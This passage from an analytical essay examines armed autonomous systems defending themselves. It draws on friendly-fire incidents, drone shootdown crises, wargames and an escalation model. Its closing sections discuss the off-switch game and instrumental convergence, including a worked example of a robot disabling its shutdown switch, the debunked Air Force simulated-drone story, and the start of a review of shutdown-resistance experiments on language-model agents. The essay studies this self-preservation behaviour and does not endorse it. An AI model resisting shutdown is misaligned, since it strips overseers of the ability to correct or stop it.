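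The official summary differs from Hawley's account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. The second battery concluded that the missile was aimed at itself and the unit it was defending. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary didn't specify which ones. Hawley's account explains more, though the public record has too little detail to show whether anyone meant to fire.

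In either version, the second check failed. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the two reports did not independently confirm each other.

The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the ban would have done. If the same ban applied to a robot that protected only itself, the worst result would be the loss of the robot.

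### A climbing airliner

The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computer, whereas the crew of an American cruiser fifteen years earlier didn't use the correct information on theirs.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reported that recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian IFF code.

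The crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. An operator had also picked up a military identification (IFF) code that Iranian F-14s used. But the operator had left the receiver aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

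Shortly before the launch, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, though the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain could have checked the report at a glance on another console, but passed it on without looking.

An Iraqi missile strike on the frigate Stark had killed 37 sailors the year before. New rules of engagement had since made it clear that commanders like Captain Will Rogers could respond to hostile intent before anyone shot at them. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before firing and had less than a minute for the final decision, while most of his attention was on the speedboats. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, close enough to launch missiles of its own.

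Nobody has fully explained the report of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation. Fogarty thought the sailor might have read out the distance, which was falling, and others mistook it for altitude. Ding describes a third possibility, that the ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a Navy aircraft landing elsewhere, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descent.

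The display made such mistakes easier to make. It showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Ding points out that the official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

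The generals and admirals who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Even without the F-14 label, Crowe wrote, the ship would have listed the contact as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

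Crowe defended Rogers by arguing that an attacker might use a civilian air corridor and transmit a civilian code. By that reasoning, the airliner's correct behaviour couldn't clear it, which counts heavily against the rule. The crew could still have answered the ship's repeated radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was busy with the climb and probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency. Fogarty also found that such warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

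Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the ship's large screens, an IFF receiver that follows the selected target, clearer warnings, and training with simulated airliners among the attackers. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement, so captains would still be allowed to fire on suspicion. The defence secretary approved his recommendations with minor modifications.

### The wrong end of the tow line

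The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. Crews can set it to fire two seconds after it detects a target, according to The Virginian-Pilot. During an exercise on 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was meant to shoot at a target towed by an American A-6E attack aircraft. Its Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer picked them up.

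A Japanese navy official first suggested that a mechanical problem had caused the accident, according to the Associated Press' *War-Game Accident Downs Plane*. Investigators later blamed human error. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain missed the mistake. Both officers faced discipline, but the newspaper mentioned no change to the gun.

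Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, a user-edited record, gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots and places the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed the target would have arrived a little over 30 seconds after the aircraft, which is about how long the officer needed to wait.

The officer aboard the destroyer switched on a very fast gun too soon, and it hit the first thing that came into range. No one aboard was in danger, so fear doesn't explain the accident. Someone controlling an uncrewed vessel from an office could make the same mistake.

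### Trusting the screen and trusting each other

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Hawley traces the Patriot crews' automation bias to the origin of the system's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is very little else to hit. The Patriot works much lower, among friendly bombers and airliners.

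When the Army fielded the Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to trust it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Over the following years, the Army also cut the crews' training and experience. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him he had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. The Army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that operators had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles while some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

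People find it hard to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and they do it badly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Such a weapon would still count as operator-supervised under the American directive.

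The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot, which makes sense because its software had been wrong. But people had full control of the Vincennes's missiles. The officer who passed on the false report that the aircraft was descending said he had believed colleagues he knew to be reliable, and he trusted them as uncritically as the Patriot crews trusted their screens. A person who approves each shot is a useful check only if they examine separate evidence and have time to do so.

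After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, and it now teaches trainees to question how the system has classified a target. As of 2017, however, training was not much longer, and operators in tests still made mistakes like those of 2003 when events departed from the script.

### When nobody answers

A missing IFF reply can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault in the receiver. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly in 2003, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

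A similar mistake happened two decades later. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F that was coming in to land on a carrier in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile like those the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing. The sailors on watch didn't know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working. A data link that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. Both aviators ejected in time. A second missile from the ship passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

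This crew also had real missiles to fear, but the Navy was much harder on the captain than it had been on Rogers. Its investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF fault also affected other ships.

A weapon can reduce this danger by testing its receiver on aircraft already known to be friendly, and by not firing autonomously if the test fails. This rule would be hard to follow on a crewed ship under missile attack, but an uncrewed ship could follow it with little risk to human life.

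### What changes with nobody aboard

It isn't established whether an uncrewed vehicle's own defences have hit the wrong target since 2020. Such an accident could easily stay secret, because the vehicle has no crew to report it and its owner may not want to. For now, most of the evidence comes from crewed weapons.

Removing the crew does not correct a bad classification. If an engineer defines an attacking boat as broadly as the Patriot's software defined a missile, the gun will fire on harmless boats wherever the operator sits. Automation bias will probably persist too, and may get worse if one person watches several vessels through a long, quiet shift. Identification links will matter more, because an uncrewed vessel depends on radio both to recognise friendly forces and to reach its operator. A drone boat under jamming would be in much the same position as the Patriot battery that lacked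 its communications equipment.

Some of the Vincennes's problems would go away on an uncrewed ship. The Vincennes was turning hard at 30 knots with one gun jammed, and its crew were shouting over the noise of the other. A remote operator could at least work in a quiet room. If the ship had fired automatically on its own data, nobody could have misheard the altitude. But it might still have fired, because the aircraft was approaching, unidentified and not answering radio calls, and a program written to match the captain's rules could have treated all of that as hostile intent.

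The largest change from removing the crew is that a weapon can wait longer before firing. Rogers and the Patriot crew had to decide before the aircraft or missile could kill them. An empty ship could have let the aircraft come close enough for a camera to show what it was. If waiting had proved a mistake, the owner would have lost only the ship, and a drone boat costs much less than a cruiser. Owners who value the machine highly will set it to fire on weaker evidence, which will bring back much of the time pressure.

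American captains got clearer permission to fire first because sailors had died on the USS Stark. A navy that copies its existing rules onto uncrewed vessels will copy that permission too. Since the permission was meant to protect sailors, the reason for it applies to an uncrewed vessel only if other people depend on that vessel for protection.

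## Does defending a robot make a crisis worse?

When a robot shoots at another country's sailors or pilots, their government has to decide how to respond. Since 2012, Iran, China and Russia have each fired at, seized or damaged American drones while not openly at war with the United States. None of the drones fired back, nobody died, and none of the incidents led directly to fighting between the two sides.

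### Gunfire, a seizure, missiles and a collision

On 1 November 2012, Iranian Su-25 attack jets intercepted an unarmed American Predator over the Persian Gulf, about 16 nautical miles from Iran's coast. The Pentagon believed the jets made at least two passes and fired at least twice, according to *Iranians Attacked U.S. Drone Over International Waters* (Marshall, 2012). The jets missed, and the Predator moved farther out to sea and returned to base. The United States complained through Swiss diplomats and said its flights would continue. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran targets unarmed US drone* suggested that a hit could have forced the Americans to retaliate.

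On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy rescue ship launched a small boat and seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The drone's mother ship, the USNS Bowditch, was within 500 yards and trying to retrieve it. The Chinese ship ignored radio demands to give it back (Cronk, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*, 2016). The drone was an unclassified glider that collected data such as salinity and water temperature. China returned it four days later, near where it had seized it (DoD News, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, 2016).

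June 2019 was much more dangerous. On 6 June, a missile shot down a Reaper, a large American drone, over Yemen. U.S. Central Command attributed the shot to the Houthis in its *Statement from US Central Command on attacks against U.S. observation aircraft* (2019). A week later, an Iranian missile passed about a kilometre from another Reaper, which was watching tankers under attack in the Gulf of Oman. On 20 June, Iran shot down a Global Hawk. U.S. Air Forces Central Command (2019) said the drone was 34 kilometres from the nearest land, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace.

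President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then stopped them, by his own account, ten minutes before they were due. He wrote that he had asked how many people would die and that a general had told him 150. He decided this was not "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", according to a collection of statements from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). He added sanctions instead.

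On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flying in front of it and dumping fuel on it, until one struck its propeller. The Americans had to bring the drone down in the sea. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) quotes a general who said the collision nearly caused both aircraft to crash. A Global Hawk flew to the region three days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. resumes drone flights over Black Sea after Russia intercept* (2023). But the Americans had moved their routes south, partly "to avoid being too provocative", an official said in Liebermann and Sciutto's *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision* (2023).

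Incidents and threats have continued. In July 2023, a Russian jet damaged a Reaper over Syria by firing flares at it, and an American commander said the jet was trying to knock the drone out of the sky (Baldor and Copp, 2023, *Russian jet damaged US drone with flares over Syria, US military says*). In June 2024, Russia's defence ministry warned that American drone flights over the Black Sea increased the risk of a direct confrontation with NATO, and the minister asked his general staff to propose a response (ABC News, *Russia warns it can respond to US drone flights over Black Sea*). In September 2025, NATO jets shot down some of the Russian drones that had flown into Poland. Poland called for talks with its allies, and Russia did not retaliate.

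### Why the incidents stayed small

Trump's own explanation for holding back was that nobody had been in the Global Hawk. He said a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". But he also had other reasons. Fortune (2019) described him as long opposed to being drawn into a conflict in the Middle East, and Vice President Pence said Trump doubted that Iran's leaders had authorised the shot. The empty drone may have given him a good argument for a decision he already favoured.

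Iran says it chose its target for the same reason. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh said his forces could have shot down a crewed P-8 surveillance aircraft nearby but picked the drone to avoid the possibility of all-out war, according to *Iran Chose To Take Out Drone Instead of Manned Navy Jet* (2019). This is a convenient claim to make afterwards, and he said the P-8 was carrying 35 people when it normally carries nine. Still, *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that an American official confirmed a P-8 had been in the area, though in international airspace.

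Russia's reactions to two losses in 2015 support this explanation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg points out that Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone that October. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The jet was also worth far more than the drone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crew.

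Governments also had time to think and could talk to each other. Iran shot down the Global Hawk at about four in the morning, and Trump cancelled the strikes that night. After the Black Sea collision, the American and Russian defence ministers spoke for the first time since October, according to Associated Press' *US, Russian military chiefs resume contact to discuss drone*. China's foreign ministry credited good communication between the two militaries with settling the glider dispute, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure* (2016).

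A government can also deny losing a drone much more easily than it can deny that a pilot was killed or captured. In July 2019 Trump announced that an American warship had destroyed an Iranian drone. Iran denied it, and so had no acknowledged loss to avenge (Vahdat and Rising, 2019, *Trump Says U.S. Destroyed Iranian Drone. Iran Says It Didn't Happen*). Such denials make the public record less reliable, because some losses may never appear in it.

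A contained incident can still cause trouble later, as when the United States cited the lost Global Hawk to justify killing General Soleimani.

### If the drones had fired back

The unarmed Predator escaped in 2012. With an anti-aircraft missile, it might have killed an Iranian pilot just off Iran's coast, and Iran would have had a death to respond to even though the United States had lost nothing. The drone might also have lost the fight, as the armed Predator over Iraq had ten years earlier.

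A glider that measures salinity is too small to carry much of a weapon, but a larger uncrewed vessel could carry one. If it had defended itself in the same position, it would have fired on sailors in a small boat. The Bowditch was only a few hundred yards from the Chinese warship, and its crew, who were in no danger from the theft, would have been the nearest Americans the Chinese could shoot back at.

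Any short-range defences a Global Hawk could carry would not have reached the missile battery that shot it down. Decoys or a small interceptor might have stopped the missile without threatening any Iranians. An automatic strike on the battery, however, would have carried out part of the attack that Trump cancelled, within minutes and before anyone had asked him. A crewed P-8 was also in the area, so the next Iranian missile might have killed Americans.

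In 2023 the Russian pilots behaved in ways that software could easily have classified as an attack. The American command accused them of incompetence as well as aggression, and software would have had great difficulty distinguishing a reckless pass from a deliberate ramming. If the Reaper had shot down an Su-27 after the first few passes, it would probably have killed a Russian pilot to prevent a collision that might never have happened. Turning away early would have protected the drone with much less risk.

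### What officers did when they lost an aircraft

These guesses rest on a few real incidents that differed in many ways. Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame to vary only whether the lost aircraft had a crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each acting as planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia uses a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost an MC-12, a crewed aircraft that does a similar job, and all four people aboard died. Each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

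None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three teams in the crewed group did. Lin-Greenberg doesn't treat seven games as a statistical test, but if three of the teams would have recommended a strike whatever they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times.

The discussions help explain the result. Members of the drone teams joked about their loss, and one asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" His team concluded that it was not going to war over a Predator. A colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Even so, the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked aircraft hangars to avoid casualties, and another settled on a single missile site.

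The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks. One team moved its flights farther from the border, much as the Americans did over the Black Sea. Another planned to escort its drones with fighters and threatened force if Katunia attacked again.

Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew, even if the pilot was captured or rescued rather than killed. A country that shoots at a crewed aircraft without killing anyone may therefore face a harsher response than one that destroys a drone.

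The games are limited evidence on this question. The players were all American, and their drone was an old model that several of them thought disposable. Their opponent, Katunia, was scripted rather than played by a second team, so nobody had to decide whether Katunia would shoot again.

The drone in the scenario was also unarmed, so its loss caused no deaths on either side. If it had killed a Katunian pilot while defending itself, Katunia's officers would have been in much the same position as the American teams that lost a crew, all of which chose force. The officers might still hold back because they accepted that their own side had attacked first. Nobody tested this, but the American teams' choices are a serious reason to doubt that there would be the same restraint if a drone shot back at people.

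### How uncrewed losses led to deaths

In another wargame, a series of attacks on uncrewed targets did end in deaths. RAND, an American research organisation, reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States and its allies in a future where both sides used large numbers of autonomous systems. Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese body, has published an account of the moves:

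1. The United States and Japan held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their warships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched.
2. China, following advice from an AI system, sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
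4. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The American players said that their next move might have been an attack on Chinese aircraft carriers.

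RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But speed didn't obviously play a part in the step that caused the first deaths. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese players decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, and then sank the submarine. The larger problem seems to have been that China attacked uncrewed targets because it thought this carried little risk, and didn't see that its opponents were losing patience. Lin-Greenberg similarly expects restraint to weaken after repeated losses, especially in countries with few drones.

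The automatic missile defences provoked no reaction in this game. They protected crewed ships from missiles, so they did not threaten anyone who kept away, and they may have seemed less menacing than an armed robot that selects boats as targets.

RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. An automatic gun on a drone boat facing a crewed boat comes uncomfortably close to the second case, because the machine decides whether the other side's sailors die, although its owner has no one at risk.

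### When two machines expect an attack

Two self-protecting machines could also provoke each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot out of fear, and so have a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

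Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats from rival countries meet at night. Each starts with a 1 per cent estimate that the other is about to attack, which is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Whenever one boat takes a defensive step, such as switching on its targeting radar or turning its gun, the other boat's software triples the odds. After *n* steps the odds are 3ⁿ to 99, so the estimated probability of an attack is

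3ⁿ ÷ (99 + 3ⁿ)

| Defensive steps by the other boat | Odds of an attack | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

The estimate passes 50 per cent at the fifth step and 80 per cent at the sixth. Under the firing thresholds worked out earlier, a boat that its designer values as highly as an innocent life would shoot after the fifth step, and one valued at a quarter as much would shoot after the sixth. If the boats take turns and each reacts in one second, one boat's estimate will pass 50 per cent eight seconds after the first move. An operator would be very unlikely to work out what was happening in that time. This is a small version of the "flash wars" that some analysts fear military AI could cause, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

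Neither boat meant to attack, so the software must be weighing the evidence wrongly. Tripling the odds is right only if a boat about to attack is three times as likely as a harmless boat to take that step. That may be true of a boat that turns its gun without provocation. But a harmless boat with defensive software will turn its gun almost every time another boat threatens it, so the movement is then very weak evidence of an attack. If each provoked step multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the estimate wouldn't pass 50 per cent until the 26th step.

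Engineers could therefore program a boat to discount reactions it had caused. To do this well, they would need to know how the other boat's software behaves, which its owner will probably keep secret. It would be simpler for one boat to stop taking threatening steps. If it stops after its third, the other boat's estimate stays at 21 per cent. Moving away might lower the estimate, if the other boat's software recognises a retreat. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, particularly attempts to calm things down.

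One side can adopt safety rules without an agreement. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, two American research organisations, ran a tabletop game about collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejected them or agreed to them and then broke them, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

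Two uncrewed boats that sink each other may not cause a war, if officers react as Lin-Greenberg's teams did. The feedback is most dangerous when one boat's software fails to detect that the other has a crew, or when crewed ships are close enough to join in. None of the real incidents tests the model, because each directly involved people on at least one side. It is also unclear how more capable AI would behave. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used AI players in a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, and argues that the source of AI escalation is still unknown.

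### The case for fighting back

The best argument for armed drones is that restraint after one attack may encourage the next. In June 2019 the Global Hawk was the third American drone to come under fire in two weeks. Over the Black Sea, Russia pushed American drones back by dumping some fuel and risking one jet. After the collision there, the Americans kept their drones more than 40 nautical miles from the Ukrainian coast, although international airspace begins at 12. A military official told CNN (*New US drone routes over Black Sea ‘definitely limit’ intelligence gathering*, 2023) that the new routes limited the intelligence the drones could gather, and there was concern that the old routes would be hard to reclaim.

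Research gives the argument some support. Lin-Greenberg reports that another of his wargames showed that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones when they expect no retaliation. According to Boston University's summary of his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, he shares Heyns's worry that leaders use force more readily when their own people are safe, and he expects conflicts to be more frequent but generally smaller. Space Daily quotes him describing drone incidents as "new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that countries can escalate without reaching a war. RAND's game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

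A simulated crisis over Taiwan in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) also suggests that a firm response to the loss of an uncrewed machine may have helped to prevent a war. One American team followed human decisions and another was led by AI. The human team sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down, but it invaded when it faced the more cautious AI-led team. The teams differed in many other ways, and we can't tell from one game of each kind which difference mattered.

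None of this evidence shows that the drone itself needs a weapon. The human team in the Taiwan game used escorts and a warning, and one of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams chose much the same combination. Escorts and warnings leave the decision to shoot with people. A government could also respond to the loss of a drone by destroying one of the attacker's drones, or by launching a cyberattack like the one the United States used against Iran in 2019. These responses give the attacker something to fear without letting a machine decide what counts as an attack.

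The incidents are also weaker evidence of probing than they seem. The Houthis and Iran are separate forces, even if Iran helped the Houthis, and Iran had a particular reason to interfere with drones that were watching attacks on tankers. Baldor and Copp report that all but one of the American aircraft in a run of Russian intercepts over Syria were Reapers. That would suggest Russian pilots were singling out drones only if crewed aircraft made up a much larger share of American flights than of the intercepts. The exception was a crewed MC-12, so having people aboard didn't always prevent an intercept.

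### Counting incidents and deaths

Arming drones could reduce the number of incidents and still increase the risk of war. Suppose opponents harass a country's unarmed drones ten times a year, and each incident has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a deadly fight. The country can expect one such fight every 20 years. If it arms its drones, incidents might fall to five a year, but some will now involve missiles fired at pilots. If the chance of a deadly fight rises to 1 in 20 per incident, the country can expect one every four years. At that level of danger, the weapons would reduce the risk only if they deterred more than nine in ten incidents.

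These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones. Useful records would give attacks per 1,000 flight hours on armed, unarmed and escorted drones, and on crewed aircraft in the same areas, along with what each government did next. They would need to include losses that governments did not disclose. Even then, militaries might send their armed drones to the most dangerous places, which would make the weapons look worse at deterring attacks than they are.

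An experiment could avoid that problem by extending Lin-Greenberg's design. Two live teams would play several rounds, with the drone randomly assigned to be unarmed, to stop only incoming missiles, or to shoot at crewed aircraft as well. The attacking team would know which kind it faced and choose whether to attack. If attackers mostly left the fully armed drones alone, and teams that lost a pilot to one still chose not to retaliate, the case for arming drones would be much stronger. If attackers avoided the missile-stopping drones just as often, there would be little reason to let a drone shoot at people.

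## Can a robot come to protect itself without being designed to?

A robot may protect itself even if its designer gives it no survival goal, because it can't finish its job if it stops working. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that almost any capable goal-seeking system would try to avoid damage, acquire resources and stop people from changing its goals, whatever those goals were. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means.

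The best-known example is a chess robot. At a 2008 conference, Ronald Arkin ended a talk on military robots by guessing that some listeners would rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, replied that a chess robot could be dangerous too. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

Suppose a patrol robot's software earns a reward of 1 for finishing a patrol and nothing otherwise, and the robot finishes 90 per cent of patrols when nobody interferes. Its expected reward is then 0.9. If there is a one in five chance that an operator will switch it off before it finishes, its expected reward falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Disabling the switch would bring it back to 0.9. Software that always picks the action with the highest expected reward will therefore disable the switch if it can, provided that doing so lowers that reward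 by less than 0.18, even though nothing in its code mentions survival.

A designer could reward the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is below 0.9, the robot still does better by staying on. If it is above 0.9, the robot does better by switching itself off at once. At exactly 0.9, it has no reason either to disable the switch or to keep it working. The right reward also changes during the patrol, because a robot that is nearly home is more likely to finish. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) report in *The Off-Switch Game* that earlier researchers had reached a similar point, where a designer could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

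These arguments show that staying on is useful for many goals, but not that a given robot will try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's own website, describes drives as tendencies that operate "unless something explicitly contradicts them". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that a system may have several goals, and that some, such as respect for people's wishes, may conflict with self-preservation. Thorstad describes a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it when asked. If the patrol robot lost 1 for disobeying an order, the 0.18 it could gain by disabling the switch would not be worth the penalty.

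*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that avoiding shutdown is the best long-run policy for most possible reward functions, at least where shutdown is permanent. But designers don't pick reward functions at random, so the proof doesn't show how likely a real robot is to have one that favors avoiding shutdown.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making the robot uncertain about what people want, instead of rewarding it for accepting shutdown. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's score is the result's value to the human, which its software can only estimate.

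Suppose a drone's software estimates a 60 per cent chance that a strike would be worth +10 to its commander and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worth −20, because the people below may be civilians. The options are then worth:

- acting alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human works best because the human blocks the bad strikes and allows the good ones. Software that maximises value to the commander would not disable its off switch, because it would lose the useful information that the human's decisions provide.

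This incentive fades as the software becomes more certain or the human makes more mistakes. If the human is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, whether the strike is good or bad, deferring in this example is worth 6 − 14*e*. That falls to zero, the value of switching off, when *e* is about 43 per cent. The same sums for more confident software give:

| Estimated chance that the strike is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
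|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the software is 99 per cent sure, an operator who is wrong one time in 40 is too unreliable to consult. But the 99 per cent is only the software's own estimate, and people need the veto most when that estimate is badly wrong. The game also deducts no points for waiting. If it deducted 1 point, perhaps because the target might get away, the drone in the third row would act alone even if the operator never made a mistake.

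Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. Software that estimates operators' error rates could likewise stop deferring to a tired operator watching a delayed video feed, even though that operator has much better judgment than a toddler.

Later versions of the game mostly confirm the pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot holds and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human can make mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

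*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is more worrying for weapons because it models a robot with information that the human lacks. Avoiding shutdown is sometimes the robot's best policy, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. Armies often send robots where people can't see, so operators will often have less information than the robot.

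Designers can't solve the problem by making the software as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence in its estimates becomes ineffective, and that the loss of effectiveness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. When its operator vetoed some of the strikes, Hamilton said, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for this, it attacked the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

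No such test took place. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation. Tuquero (2023) reported the same correction in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*. Full Fact could not trace the thought experiment's source, as it reported in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023).

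The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. As a thought experiment, it is the off-switch game with a robot that is certain of its objective. The robot earns the same points for destroying a site whether or not the commander wanted it destroyed, so a veto can only lower its score.

The story also doesn't explain how the drone could have fired on its operator without permission if it needed a human's permission for every strike. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. Software may accept a penalty if it can gain more points by doing so, but it can't fire a gun that requires a human's signal, no matter how many points it would gain.

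### What happened when researchers tried to switch AI models off

An AI system shows shutdown resistance when it prevents people from switching it off or delays them. Most experiments on this behaviour use agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Researchers give the agent a task and some software tools, then tell it to stop or let it discover that it will be stopped.

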